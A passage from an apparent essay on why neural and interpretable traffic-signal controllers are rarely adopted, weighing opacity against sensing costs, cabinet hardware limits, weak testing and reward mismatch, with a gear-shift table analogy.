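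*SymLight* also cites a figure from 2021 that fewer than 5 per cent of signalised intersections in North America use adaptive control. The figure covers adaptive control of every kind, including older systems that follow rules written by engineers. The rarity of these older systems suggests that opacity isn't the main obstacle to adoption, and that other obstacles have little to do with neural networks. Opacity may still play a part, because some of the older systems are commercial products whose full rules the buyer can't inspect.

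Sensing is probably one of them, because the formula of Ault and colleagues needs more data than ordinary detectors provide. Ault and colleagues list possible sources, including Wi-Fi scanning and even satellites, so the technology exists, but an agency would still have to buy it, connect it and maintain it at each intersection. Supplying a readable formula with data would cost just as much as supplying a neural network with the same inputs.

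Hardware is a less convincing obstacle, at least for small networks. *SymLight* argues that the cheap computers in signal cabinets lack the memory and speed for neural policies, and that compressing the networks often harms their performance. This may be true of large networks, but the parameters of FRAP, one of the better neural traffic controllers, take up less than six kilobytes, and a controller that acts every few seconds has plenty of time to compute.

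Poor testing may matter more than whether a policy is readable. Ault and colleagues criticise earlier studies for using artificial traffic, leaving out turning vehicles and relying on long and unsafe training. *SymLight* points out that agencies judge a system by travel times, total traffic served or emissions, which the local rewards used to train networks may not reflect. An agency could reasonably reject a controller for any of these reasons, even if it could read the whole policy.

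The gear-shift table is better evidence that opacity matters, because engineers in industry accepted a large loss of fuel economy to get a form they could inspect and install. But besides transparency, their stated reasons included the standard and the limited computing power in vehicles. To separate these causes in traffic control, a supplier could offer agencies a network and a readable policy with the same sensors, price and performance, and record which one they choose and why.
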